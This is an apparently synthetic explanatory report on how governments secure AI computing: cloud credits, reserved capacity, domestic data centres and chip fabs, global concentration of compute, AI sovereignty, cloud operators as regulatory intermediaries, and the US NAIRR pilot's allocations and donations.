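# Building Domestic Chip and Data-Centre Capacity or Renting Cloud Computing: The Choice Behind National AI Access

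## What are the options for a government that needs AI computing?

Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run AI models. Most of it now comes from AI chips, which are processors designed for the arithmetic in these models and installed by the thousand in data centres. Ministries, universities, hospitals and armed forces that want advanced AI need a steady supply of compute, and few own enough. A government can rent it from a cloud company, which owns the machines and lets customers use them over a network. It can also pay for its own data centre and fill it with imported chips, or subsidise domestic chip factories. These options differ greatly in how soon they provide compute and how much they cost, and each leaves the government dependent on others at a different point in the supply chain.

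The choice became a political question in the early 2020s. In 2022 the United States passed the CHIPS and Science Act, which set aside $52.7 billion for domestic chip manufacturing and research, according to Metavert's *Sovereign AI Infrastructure*. American researchers and officials also proposed a national AI research resource, which now exists as a pilot, to provide shared computing for scientists who could not afford their own. Meanwhile, the US government made foreign access to chips less certain. According to the February 2026 annual filing of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, the government restricted exports of the company's best products to China and Russia in August 2022, and in October 2023 extended the licensing rules to countries including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam.

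A month after that extension, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a conference in Paris that "every region and every country needs to build their sovereign AI". *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) traces the spread of the term "sovereign AI" to that speech, to similar remarks in Dubai and to the sales programme that Nvidia launched in February 2024. It calls Nvidia a primary driver and beneficiary of the idea. Sovereign AI reportedly accounts for about $30 billion of the company's revenue, or 14 percent. Huang's commercial interest does not make him wrong, but much of the vocabulary in this debate began as sales language.

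### The path of one AI chip

An AI chip starts as a design. Nvidia supplies about 86 percent of the market, according to figures Akimitsu (2026) compiled in *Artificial Intelligence* for each step of the supply chain. AMD competes with Nvidia, and Broadcom helps large data-centre operators such as Google design their own chips (*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, 2026). All of them rely on specialised design software, and three firms hold 74 percent of that market.

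Nvidia owns no chip factory, so it sends its designs to a fab, a plant that builds circuits on discs of silicon called wafers. For the most advanced processors, the fab nearly always belongs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), though Nvidia also lists Samsung as a supplier. Akimitsu puts Taiwan's share of leading-edge production at 92 percent. The fab prints the finest patterns with extreme-ultraviolet light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. It produces the processor dies, the small rectangles cut from each wafer, roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends.

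A bare die is of little use for AI, because it processes data faster than ordinary memory can deliver it. It needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory right beside it. Three companies make all of this memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. A separate step, called advanced packaging, joins the memory to the processor. For today's leading chips, TSMC places the die and the memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon, with short, very dense wiring between them. TSMC does about 90 percent of this work too.

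Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet handle final assembly and testing, building the chips into boards, servers and racks. A data-centre operator installs the racks and supplies electricity, cooling and network connections. The operator is often one of the largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers. Three of these, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google, together hold 63 percent of the cloud infrastructure market. They sell time on the machines, usually by the chip-hour (one chip in use for one hour). The customer, perhaps a university laboratory or a tax office, logs in to use the machines and receives a bill.

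Shortages can arise at any of these steps and shift from one to another. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates how much of the world's supply the four largest American designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) consumed. In late 2024 and early 2025 they used nearly all of TSMC's packaging output. As TSMC expanded packaging, memory became the tighter constraint, and Epoch AI expects that shortage to last through 2027, with all three memory makers effectively sold out. Processor wafers were less scarce. The four designers used only about 11 percent of leading-edge capacity in 2024 and 2025, and could get more by outbidding makers of phones and PCs. So a country that owned a leading-edge fab in 2025, but no memory or packaging plants, would have controlled the least scarce part of the AI chip supply chain. Wafers may become scarcer, since the next generation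 of chips will need more of the newest ones.

### Four options, from credits to factories

The options form a ladder. Each rung brings more of the chain under the government's ownership, costs more and takes longer.

| Option | Typical lead time | Size of commitment | Dependence that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud credits | Days to weeks | Small: a grant or a donation with an end date | The cloud company's prices, terms and goodwill, and everything upstream of it |
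| Reserved rented capacity | Weeks if the chips are free, months if the provider must install them | Millions to billions of dollars, under a contract of one to several years | The cloud company, the law of its home country, and its chip suppliers |
| Domestically owned data centre with imported chips | About 90 days at best for a prefabricated system; one to several years for a new site, longer where the grid is full | Hundreds of millions to tens of billions of dollars, plus new chips every few years | Chip designer and its software, foreign fabs, memory and packaging, export licences |
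| Domestic chip making | Most of a decade | Tens of billions of dollars, then continuing investment | Lithography machines, design software, materials, and usually memory and packaging |

These figures are orders of magnitude, and individual projects fall outside them. *Cloud credits* are prepaid or donated rights to use a cloud company's computers up to a set value. They suit a researcher who needs a few thousand chip-hours this month, but they stop when the balance runs out or the donor ends its support. *Reserved capacity* is more dependable. The government pays for a fixed number of chips over a fixed period, whether or not it uses them, and other customers cannot take them. A renter also benefits from the provider's place in the queue for chips. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that governments may do better by relying on a hyperscaler's bargaining power with Nvidia than by buying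 from Nvidia directly.

On the third rung, getting power often takes longer than getting chips. Nvidia sells "AI factories", predesigned data centres that come with hardware, networking and software, and Meinhardt and colleagues found public records of them in 25 countries by June 2026. They report that some can be ready in as little as 90 days, though this assumes the site already has power. In the United States, Akimitsu notes, a typical new power station waits about five years for a grid connection, and new transmission lines can take four to eight years to build. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) catalogued 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States, with a combined value of $360 billion. That averages a little under half a billion dollars each, but the true average must be higher because many projects' values were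 not disclosed.

Cloud companies sell "sovereign clouds", which fall between renting and owning and come with promises about where data stays, who runs the machines and whose law applies. In some, the cloud company still runs everything but adds technical controls. In others, a local company operates the cloud company's technology, or the whole installation sits in a secure building with no outside connection. Depending on the contract, the arrangement may be closer to renting or to owning.

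Making advanced chips, the most ambitious option, takes far more money than the others. *FinanceHarness* (2026) puts TSMC's planned capital spending for 2026 at $60–64 billion, with 70 to 80 percent going to advanced processes. TSMC, already the leader, thus plans to invest more in one year than the CHIPS Act provided in total. The two sums are not directly comparable, because subsidies cover only part of a fab's cost, but they give an idea of the spending a newcomer would have to compete with. The United States has mostly tried to attract the leader instead, as with TSMC's plants in Arizona.

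### Domestic and foreign landlords

An American agency that rents from AWS, Microsoft or Google deals with a domestic firm under domestic law, whereas a French or Kenyan agency deals with a foreign one. The American agency's concern is market power. Sitaraman and Parek (2025), in *The Global Rise of Public AI*, compared public programmes under nine governments and found that contracting with private providers was the quickest way to get started. They warn that such contracts can entrench dominant firms and leave the state without the technical knowledge to bargain well. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, also identifies a conflict of interest, because the same companies can supply infrastructure, develop models, invest in start-ups and compete with their own customers. He acknowledges that smaller models and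 rented capacity lower some barriers to entry.

Most other governments have this problem and a second one, because their cloud provider is subject to a foreign state. *Digital Sovereignty as a Quality Attribute for Software Architectures* (2026) quotes observers who describe European governments and companies as "bound hand and foot" to American cloud providers, and who add that customers rarely manage even to move a service from one American provider to another. A foreign company may still operate a data centre built at home. American companies operate 18 percent of the projects that Richardson and colleagues catalogued, but those projects account for 48 percent of the investment. These figures are a first estimate from public sources. Data collection ended in 2024, and the team could not identify an operator for about half of the projects.

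China is a third case. Its cloud companies are domestic, and the state has significant influence over many of them, according to Sitaraman and Parek. China's difficulty is with chips. Nvidia considers itself "effectively foreclosed" from the Chinese data-centre market because of American export rules and Beijing's discouragement of buyers.

### Access, control and resilience

Governments that need AI computing can have three aims, which are often confused. *Access* means getting enough suitable compute at a price the user can afford. *Control* means deciding how the compute is used and under whose law. *Resilience* means keeping the compute available in a crisis, such as a war, a sanction, a broken cable or a supplier's decision to stop service. A policy that serves one aim may do nothing for the others, or may harm them.

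Renting serves the aim of access better than any other aim. Governments can usually buy access, but only within limits that other governments set. Kazakhstan had a budget for its first supercomputer but still had to wait because American export controls held up the Nvidia chips, according to Meinhardt and colleagues.

Control is partly a legal matter. A state may claim authority over what happens on its territory and over its own nationals, including companies, when they act abroad. Richardson and colleagues stress that the two claims can overlap, so that a data centre in one country with an operator from another falls under both. A renter can choose the territory more easily than it can escape the claims of the operator's home government. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, rates confining processing to a chosen jurisdiction as ready for deployment now,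 with AWS, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all offering some form of it. A customer can thus keep its data in a given region without owning servers, but the operator's home government may still claim authority over the operator.

Measures that strengthen control can reduce resilience. HFS Research, an analyst firm, cites what happened at the AWS data centres in Bahrain in March 2026. Data-residency rules tied some customers' work to that region, so the work could not move elsewhere when the region was struck. A rental contract without that restriction might have kept those services running.

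Owning chips helps a government in some crises. If the seller's country stops exporting them, the chips the government already holds will keep working, which gives it time, but it will lose access to additional chips, replacements and some of the support. A domestic fab would address the supply of new chips, but only if its own inputs kept arriving. China produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, a metal that chipmakers need in small amounts, and banned its export to the United States in 2024. Akimitsu shows why the price of such an input is the lesser concern. A price rise increases a product's cost in proportion to the input's share of that cost, so if gallium made up one percent of a chip's cost, doubling its price would add about one percent, whereas without any gallium the chip could not be made at all.

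Creating jobs, exports and local industry is another legitimate motive. But these don't in themselves provide secure access to computing, and a programme that creates them may not advance any of the three aims.

### What "AI sovereignty" means

Governments often group these aims under "AI sovereignty", a term with no agreed definition. Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026) separates "harder" versions, in which every component of a country's AI is domestic, from "softer" ones, in which the government keeps some strategic control over its dependencies. The hard version is out of reach for most countries, and the soft one may create a false sense of security, since suppliers keep their leverage. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares two other definitions. The World Economic Forum's focuses on reducing a nation's reliance on foreign technology. IBM's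 covers the capacity of a nation or an organisation to control its AI systems, so a company could meet it by running software on its own premises.

*Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) treats sovereignty as a spectrum of strategies for making independent decisions about AI. It judges self-sufficiency across the whole supply chain infeasible for almost any country and recommends "managed interdependence": mapping dependencies, spreading them over several suppliers and keeping the ability to switch. Two of the institutions behind the report, Brookings and the Centre for European Policy Studies, take donations from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which gain if governments keep buying from them. The report discloses this, and the supply chain described above independently supports its main finding, because several points in the chain have only one supplier. Even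 the United States and China owe their place among the report's leaders in computing hardware to chip design.

Whether computing counts as domestic depends on which test a country applies: the location of the data centre, the nationality of its operator, or the nationality of the company that designed its chips. A data centre outside Paris that Microsoft runs on Nvidia chips is French by location but American by operator and chip designer. If a French firm took over the operation, the chip designer would still be American. Sellers prefer the test they can meet. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026), which examines how AWS, Microsoft and Google present their European clouds, finds that they emphasise control over data within a territory's borders, which an American company can offer.

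The European Union has begun to legislate on this choice through its Cloud and AI Development Act, which sets four tiers of sovereignty, according to Tech Policy Press. The requirements for European ownership and location get stricter as the work becomes more sensitive. For work that is not sensitive, keeping the data in Europe is mostly enough, so American and Chinese providers can compete for it.

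## How concentrated is AI computing, and whom does that help or harm?

The tests for whether computing counts as domestic (where the data centre stands, who operates it and who made its chips) produce different results when used to measure how concentrated the world's supply is. A University of Oxford census of nine large cloud companies found 132 cloud regions (clusters of large, interconnected data centres) with AI chips, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. The United States had 26, China 22 and the European Union 27, so the EU looks level with the United States by location but is far behind by operator. American companies run 87 of the 132 regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder.

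The OECD acknowledges in *The geography of AI compute* that the census shows which types of chip a region offers but not how many. A region with a few hundred AI chips counts as much as one with a hundred thousand.

### Where the chips are

Europe's apparent parity does not hold in estimates of the quantity of compute. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs and production data to estimate where AI chips ended up. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18 percent.

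CSET still uses older figures of 75 percent for the United States and 15 percent for China, as does *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed projects kept by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research group. Those figures come from a 2025 inventory of large AI clusters that covered only 10 to 20 percent of world capacity. Epoch AI's estimate is probably better, though smuggling makes any figure for China uncertain.

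Data centres of all kinds are less concentrated than AI chips. The United States had 55 percent of hyperscale capacity in late 2025, up from 52 percent three years earlier, according to TechInsights' *Hyperscale Spending Spree is Driving Dramatic Growth in Data Center Capacity*. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 5,427 American data centres, more than ten times as many as in any other country, but that count does not reflect their size.

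The capacity also clusters within countries. Synergy Research Group's *US Rises Again as Synergy Updates Its Ranking* (2026) reports that twenty cities or states hold 60 percent of hyperscale capacity, with Northern Virginia and Greater Beijing accounting for 17 percent. Fifteen of the twenty are American, up from thirteen two years earlier, and only one, Dublin, is European. Dublin, Amsterdam and Singapore have slipped down the ranking because of local constraints, so some of the concentration reflects where companies can get power and permission to build.

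### Who operates the data centres

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google has the most, with about a quarter of all AI compute sold since 2022. These figures are based on company disclosures and analysts' estimates, and leave out smuggled chips.

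Cloud revenue is a little more evenly spread. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) gives Amazon 26 percent of the market, Microsoft 19 percent and Google 16 percent. Their combined share of 61 percent is one point lower than a year earlier. Amazon lost three points in that time and Google gained three, while SpaceX and Anthropic entered the top ten for the first time. Customers can therefore choose among competing providers, but most of them are American. Alibaba, the largest Chinese provider, has 4 percent.

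Richardson and colleagues tried to find out who runs the data centres in each country, which global shares don't show. They searched 193 countries and catalogued 775 projects in 123 of them. For each country, they used a standard question to ask Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether the country had any "sovereign compute projects", including partnerships with large companies. Where the answer was unclear, they searched Google and industry databases. They took nothing directly from the AI-written summaries and checked every entry by hand.

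The cut-off in the third quarter of 2024 matters because the field is growing fast. CNAS counted more new government-backed infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024.

A plain count of projects would give a university cluster the same weight as a billion-dollar campus. Few sources disclosed how many chips a project had, so the team weighted each one by its reported investment, assuming that twice the money buys about twice the compute. That is a rough assumption, because large buyers get discounts and construction costs vary between countries. The weighting changes the results considerably:

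| Operator | Share of all projects | Share of all value | Share of AI projects | Share of AI project value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic (other than Chinese) | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

The table's main weakness is its last row, the 36 percent of project value with no identified operator. If American companies ran none of those projects, their share of the value would stay at 48 percent, and if they ran all of them it would be 84 percent. Among projects with a known operator, it is about 75 percent. Richardson and colleagues suggest that 48 percent may understate the American role, but their method probably made American operators easier to identify. They started with a list of ten American, twelve Chinese and only four other well-known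 operators, so a small local company was more likely to be recorded as "not identified". The true share may therefore be closer to 48 percent than to 75. Chinese operators are probably undercounted too, since information on projects in China is scarce.

Only five countries (Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia) had recorded investment from both American and Chinese companies. Of the two groups, only American companies had recorded investment in another 26 countries, and only Chinese companies in eight, mostly in Africa and South Asia.

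### Who makes the chips

Nvidia designed the chips behind more than 60 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest. That is well below the 86 percent market share that Akimitsu gives for Nvidia, probably because it includes chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres. About three-quarters of Google's compute runs on its own designs, as Epoch AI found in *Who owns the world's compute?*

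Governments outside the United States have less choice. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed processors in every AI project for which they could identify the chips. CNAS lists Nvidia as a supplier to 45 percent of government-backed infrastructure projects. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the main Chinese alternative, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, Huawei's output could fall to around 1 percent of Nvidia's by 2028.

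Manufacturing is more concentrated still, and by this measure the United States is itself dependent, since it relies on TSMC like everyone else.

### Private and public budgets

The ownership figures reflect what companies are willing to spend. Fortune reported in October 2026, in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*, that Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026 and Alphabet, Google's parent, up to $205 billion. Their combined plans exceed the $360 billion disclosed for all the projects in Richardson and colleagues' dataset.

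The Carnegie Endowment puts this year's spending by the biggest American technology companies on computing clusters at about $670 billion, or 2 percent of US GDP. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects $770 billion of capital spending by the hyperscalers. Five large technology companies spent just over $400 billion in 2025, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

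Public programmes have much smaller budgets. At $220 billion a year, Amazon spends about $600 million a day. At that rate, it would spend the $3.54 billion budget of Abu Dhabi's government AI cloud, one of the larger projects in the CNAS index, in six days. Spain's planned AI centre for health research, at $97 million, equals four hours of Amazon's spending, and an AI extension to France's Adastra supercomputer, at about $26 million, equals one hour. The University of Cape Town's grant of about $4.2 million for a shared African facility equals ten minutes.

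These comparisons are crude because Amazon's capital spending also pays for warehouses and ordinary servers, and most governments fund more than one project. But few governments spend much in total. Ten countries account for about 90 percent of all disclosed public investment in the CNAS index, with the United Arab Emirates and Japan making up nearly two-thirds. Elsewhere, a country's total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars, and these totals include announced plans as well as money already spent.

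Budgets of that size are too small to match the hyperscalers in training the largest models, but they can still be useful for other work. The Cape Town project aims to serve about 100 users in its first year and 300 by its third. For these users, the relevant comparison is with having no reliable access.

### Queues and prices

A hyperscaler divides its AI chips among its research laboratories, its own products (such as search and advertising) and rental to customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not determine which of these takes the most chips. A university that rents chips from Google therefore competes for them with other customers and with Google's own laboratories and products.

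The largest tenants are AI developers. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. Most AI compute probably doesn't go to leading developers yet, but Epoch AI finds that OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute is growing faster than the world's supply.

*AWS vs Azure vs Google Cloud* (Sean, 2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google were all short of capacity in the third quarter of 2026. Even some of the biggest owners rent from others. Meta has signed cloud deals with Google and CoreWeave, and Microsoft rents capacity from smaller cloud companies and then rents it out to its own customers.

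In a shortage, a provider has good reason to favour customers who commit to large volumes for several years, because those commitments help finance the next data centre. A ministry with a large, steady need can make such a commitment, but a laboratory that needs a few thousand chip-hours before a deadline cannot, and it may have to wait or accept older chips. Cloud companies don't generally publish their waiting lists, so it is hard to tell how much this harms small customers.

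The evidence on prices is indirect. Spending on cloud services rose 55 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while Synergy Research Group put the growth of hyperscale capacity at 36 percent. The gap could come from higher prices, but also from heavier use of machines or a shift towards more expensive AI hardware, so it is weak evidence that concentration has raised prices.

### Countries with no AI data centre

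The Oxford census found AI cloud regions in only 33 countries, nine of which had hardware suited to running models but not training them. Brazil was the only country in South America with such a region, and South Africa the only one in Africa. The census missed smaller local providers, so some other countries will have a little capacity of their own. World Bank figures on data centres that rent space to several companies, a broader measure, show a similar divide. High-income countries had 77 percent of this capacity in June 2025, and low-income countries had less than 0.1 percent.

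Customers can rent compute across borders, so The Decoder overstates the problem when it concludes that more than 150 nations have virtually no access to the compute needed to train modern models. The World Bank describes compute as highly tradable and puts the American share of cloud exports at 87 percent. A researcher in Nairobi can log in to machines in Virginia or Dublin if she can pay the bill and the provider accepts her as a customer.

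Having no data centre at home still has drawbacks. The OECD lists slower responses in real-time applications, fewer local jobs, less investment, and a weaker ability to enforce rules on the machines. Slower responses matter little for training a model, which can run for weeks without anyone needing an instant reply. A poor country whose main problem is the price of chip-hours may therefore gain more from help paying for them than from a data centre of its own.

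### What scale does for customers

Customers who rent from large providers share some of the benefits of the providers' size. Designing an AI chip costs about the same whether a company installs ten thousand or a million, so only a very large operator can spread that cost over enough chips to justify making its own. Google has done so, which gives its customers an alternative to Nvidia. Large operators can also buy in bulk and keep their machines busier, because their customers' busy periods may fall at different times. All of this lowers the operator's cost per chip-hour. How much of the saving reaches customers depends on competition, and providers are under less pressure to pass it on during a shortage.

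Concentration has also risen while total supply grew quickly. Stanford HAI reports that the world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, to the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. At that rate, it would have grown about eightfold between early 2024 and the end of 2025. The share held by owners outside the top five fell from 37 to 29 percent in that period, but the amount of compute these owners held would still have grown about sixfold.

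American projects also move faster than those in most other countries, according to the Carnegie Endowment. In *Synergy Reports that U.S. Data Center Capacity Will Continue to Balloon* (2026), Synergy Research Group expects the hyperscalers to double the capacity of their own American data centres within two years. Outside the United States, Richardson and colleagues found reports of serious setbacks at 12 percent of projects. The share was 36 percent in Russia, 30 percent in Malaysia and 25 percent in France and the Netherlands. The usual causes were politics and regulation, or a lack of money, energy, skilled staff or chips.

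A large operator has money and experience, but it needs the same permits and grid connections as anyone else. The Carnegie Endowment calls the American lead fragile, citing limited grid capacity, tightening permit rules and political opposition.

### Cloud operators as overseers

Concentration may also make AI easier to regulate, because a regulator would have only a few large cloud operators to supervise. Richardson and colleagues build on a 2024 proposal by Heim and others, *Governing Through the Cloud*, which treats these operators as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. Training the most advanced models takes vast amounts of compute, which many developers rent. Cloud operators need to know who is paying, how many chips the customer has and for how long, so they could keep records for regulators, check who their customers are, and verify a developer's promises about how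 much compute it will use. They could also cut off service to a developer that broke the rules.

Rented chips are also easier to track than sold ones because they stay in the operator's building, where the operator can switch them off. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, out of the control of the companies and governments that meant to restrict them. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total compute.

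If many governments and companies owned large clusters, regulators would have to deal with many more operators, and some would answer to states that did not want to cooperate. On this view, spreading compute widens access but makes oversight somewhat harder.

The argument that cloud providers can act as a check on AI developers has several gaps. Google and Meta train models on their own chips, as does SpaceX since taking over the AI developer xAI, so no separate provider is checking them. A separate provider may depend on the developer for revenue or own a stake in it. Billing records show how much compute a customer used but not necessarily what for, and a developer could split its work among several providers. Some large customers are also becoming owners. Anthropic, for example, planned to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026.

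Supervising a few hyperscalers could catch the very largest training runs but could miss smaller ones done elsewhere. SK Telecom, a South Korean company, led the development of a government-backed model with 519 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). According to the CNAS index, it trained the model for about 73 days on at most 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips, which it had bought itself. Those chips provide less than one ten-thousandth of the world's AI compute, and a great many organisations can afford a training run of that size on their own machines.

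Access to AI computing can widen without making oversight much harder. A government that pays for researchers to use a large cloud adds users without adding operators. A public computing centre adds an operator, but it can check its users and keep records just as a company can. Oversight becomes harder mainly when large clusters belong to owners who aren't required to do the same. A facility the size of Cape Town's is too small to make much difference.

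### One government's hand on the switch

A foreign government may accept all of this and still object to who would be in charge. Because the largest operators are American, the US government would hold most of the power to demand records or stop a service. Richardson and colleagues estimate that the United States could claim authority over about 76 percent of the world's compute. This figure combines the 54 percent of data-centre capacity inside the country with the 48 percent of the remaining capacity that American companies operate. The same method gives up to 80 percent for AI data centres.

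The method applies one average to every foreign country, including China, where American operators have little presence. Epoch AI's newer location figures allow a more careful estimate. They place 72 percent of AI compute in the United States and 18 percent outside both the United States and China. If American companies run 56 percent of that 18 percent, the United States could claim authority over about 82 percent of all AI compute. No other state could make a claim on that scale. China has comparable laws, but Richardson and colleagues traced only 1 percent of the recorded investment to Chinese operators working outside China. Actual control also depends on enforcement, the company's cooperation and agreements with the host country.

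These powers would also serve purposes other than safety. Richardson and colleagues present operators as a way for the United States to influence AI abroad, second only to export controls and able to reach chips already installed in other countries. CSET describes most countries as caught in "weaponized interdependence", in which a state can use others' reliance on it to pressure them. It also calls chips, cloud services and models "critical chokepoints" through which the United States can remain closely tied to its allies' AI ecosystems. An ally could reasonably see these chokepoints as a threat, because operators can be ordered to cut off a ministry during a trade dispute, just as they can cut off a reckless developer.

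The objection is strong against relying on American operators under American rules alone, but weaker against using operators as overseers in general, since French or Indian operators could keep the same records and check customers in the same way. For that to work across borders, governments would have to agree on which customers operators must check, who may see the records and what would justify cutting someone off. Richardson and colleagues expect that the United States would have to negotiate its claims with host countries anyway. Until such agreements exist, a government that rents from an American company must accept exposure to Washington to get the safety benefit.

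## What have cloud credits and subsidised access delivered?

Governments can pay for researchers' computing without building a data centre. Some offer free time on existing machines, and others cover part of users' cloud bills. The best-known free programme is the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), led by the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds university research. In 2020 Congress told NSF and the White House science office to study the idea. A pilot opened in January 2024, offering time on federal supercomputers along with credits, software and model access from companies. In its first two and a half years, the pilot served about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states, as Bruch (2026) reports in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations Center*.

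### From application to expiry

Applicants to the NAIRR pilot must explain in a proposal of up to three pages how much computing their project needs and why. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) includes an example of an excellent request for new applicants. The team making that request planned about 200 training runs and knew from earlier work that each took roughly 500 hours on an Nvidia A100, the generation before the H100. It split the work between two machines and asked for 50,000 hours on Nvidia chips and 25,000 on Intel ones. In another example, a public data service with a million users a month asked for $16,000 worth of access to an OpenAI model for a year.

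At least two reviewers check that each proposal fits the programme's focus areas, that the team is ready to start and that its calculations are correct. A matching committee, with a member from every organisation that supplies resources, then assigns the successful projects to machines. The committee can reduce a request or move it to a machine with more capacity available. Dahan, Michael and colleagues (2026) tell applicants in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* to expect a decision within three months, then one to three weeks of setup. The team has up to 12 months to use its allocation and must make the results public. If it needs more, it can apply for a supplement through a similar process.

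A research credit can therefore take nearly four months to arrive, while a paying customer could rent the same chips within days. NSF has tried to shorten the wait with start-up awards, which last up to three months and are decided within two weeks. The NAIRR Pilot also raised its time limit for projects from six months, in its first call in early 2024, to 12 months that May. Even so, a doctoral student who depends on the programme will need several awards in a row, with no guarantee of the next.

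The NAIRR Pilot covers machine time but not salaries. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, applicants should already have money for the research itself. This keeps allocations from going to teams that can't use them, but it also favours laboratories that already hold grants, which are less likely to be the ones most short of computing.

### Who decides what gets studied

NSF steers the research through its list of focus areas, which has changed several times. The first call gave priority to safe, secure and trustworthy AI, including work on testing models and protecting them from attack. The list in Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*, from May 2024, was much broader and included cancer treatment, farming, manufacturing and climate. By September 2025 the list no longer named those four areas and covered scientific discovery, automation, open-source tools and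 workforce training, along with AI interpretability, security and trust.

The effect is milder than the lists suggest, because reviewers may still consider other projects after those that fit. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* presents work on crop pests and cervical cancer among the programme's achievements. Decisions about research grants may have a stronger effect. Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* (2026) reports that NSF began terminating grants en masse in April 2025, including some on deepfake detection. A team that loses its grant may be unable to use its computing allocation, whatever the reviewers thought of the project.

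Companies have influence too, because they choose what to give and sometimes to whom. NSF publishes a list of their pledges, from which these are examples:

| Donor | Pledge | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $30 million, including $24 million of computing on its DGX Cloud | General research, plus software and training |
| Microsoft | $20 million in Azure cloud credits | General research, with tools for health and trustworthy AI |
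| Vocareum | $2.4 million in online notebooks and cloud access | Courses for 20,000 students |
| OpenAI | Up to $1.25 million in model access and accounts | Safety, evaluation and social effects; historically Black colleges and minority-serving institutions |
| Voltage Park | One million H100-hours | General research |
| Amazon Web Services | Credits for at least 20 projects | General research |
| Anthropic | Access to its Claude model for 10 researchers | Climate-related projects |

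Since August 2025, donors have also been able to work directly with chosen teams through a track called Deep Partnerships. OpenMined, one of the non-profit donors, welcomes the track in *Two Years In* as a way to sustain collaborations it had already tested in the pilot.

Critics of such schemes reasonably worry that donors are using credits to win future customers. A student who learns on one company's platform and writes code for it has a reason to stay when the credits run out. NSF's progress figures don't cover what recipients buy afterwards, so the size of this effect is unknown. There are some safeguards against more direct influence. Peer reviewers judge proposals before the matching committee sees them, and applicants who want only government-funded machines can ask to be hidden from the companies. Many teams have used these machines. Antypas (2025), in *Overview of NSF's Office of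 Advanced Cyberinfrastructure*, counted 266 projects on agency-supported resources and 172 on industry-supported ones, with some projects using both.

### What the donations were worth

The pledges to which NSF attaches a dollar value add up to about $57 million. That fits the expectation at launch, reported in Fierce Sensors' *NAIRR pilot gets $30M from Nvidia, $20M from Azure*, of tens of millions of dollars from federal agencies and a similar amount from the private sector. Spread evenly over 900 teams, $57 million would be about $64,000 each, though some of it is software and staff time that only certain projects can use. NSF gives no dollar value for Voltage Park's gift of a million hours, which is enough to run 114 H100 chips for a year.

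The headline value of a pledge also does not show whether new applicants can still use it. By September 2025 the programme's slides listed Nvidia's DGX Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud as "On Pause", and they were still paused in January 2026. The slides give no reason, but the donations may have been used up, since Argonne had warned in its 2024 call that resources might leave the pilot once projects had claimed them. Whatever the reason, new applicants could no longer request the largest single donation of computing on the list.

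Meanwhile, NSF was buying chips for the supercomputer centres. Johnson's *Investing in the Future of Research* describes pilot-funded upgrades at San Diego, Purdue and the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, totalling 492 recent Nvidia chips. The San Diego upgrade cost $5.3 million and included 136 H100s, storage and support for two years of operation. NAIRR is therefore only partly a credit scheme, and much of what it provides is time on publicly funded machines.

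### How much computing there is

CSET estimated the pilot's initial capacity in 2024 by adding up the processing speeds of its six public computing resources. The total was 3.77 exaFLOPS (3.77 quintillion calculations per second), about as much as 5,000 H100s provide. The total excluded donated cloud time.

That figure overstates what researchers received, partly because the machines had other users. CSET multiplied each machine's speed by the hours set aside for AI projects and got the equivalent of less than ten days of all the machines running at full speed. It judged this enough to train a model such as GPT-3.5 once, but too little for GPT-4. The estimate leaves out 750,000 hours that the programme had not assigned to a particular machine. Also, 87.5 percent of the capacity came from one supercomputer, Summit, which was due to close in October 2024. Without it, the original machines were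 equivalent to only about 600 H100s.

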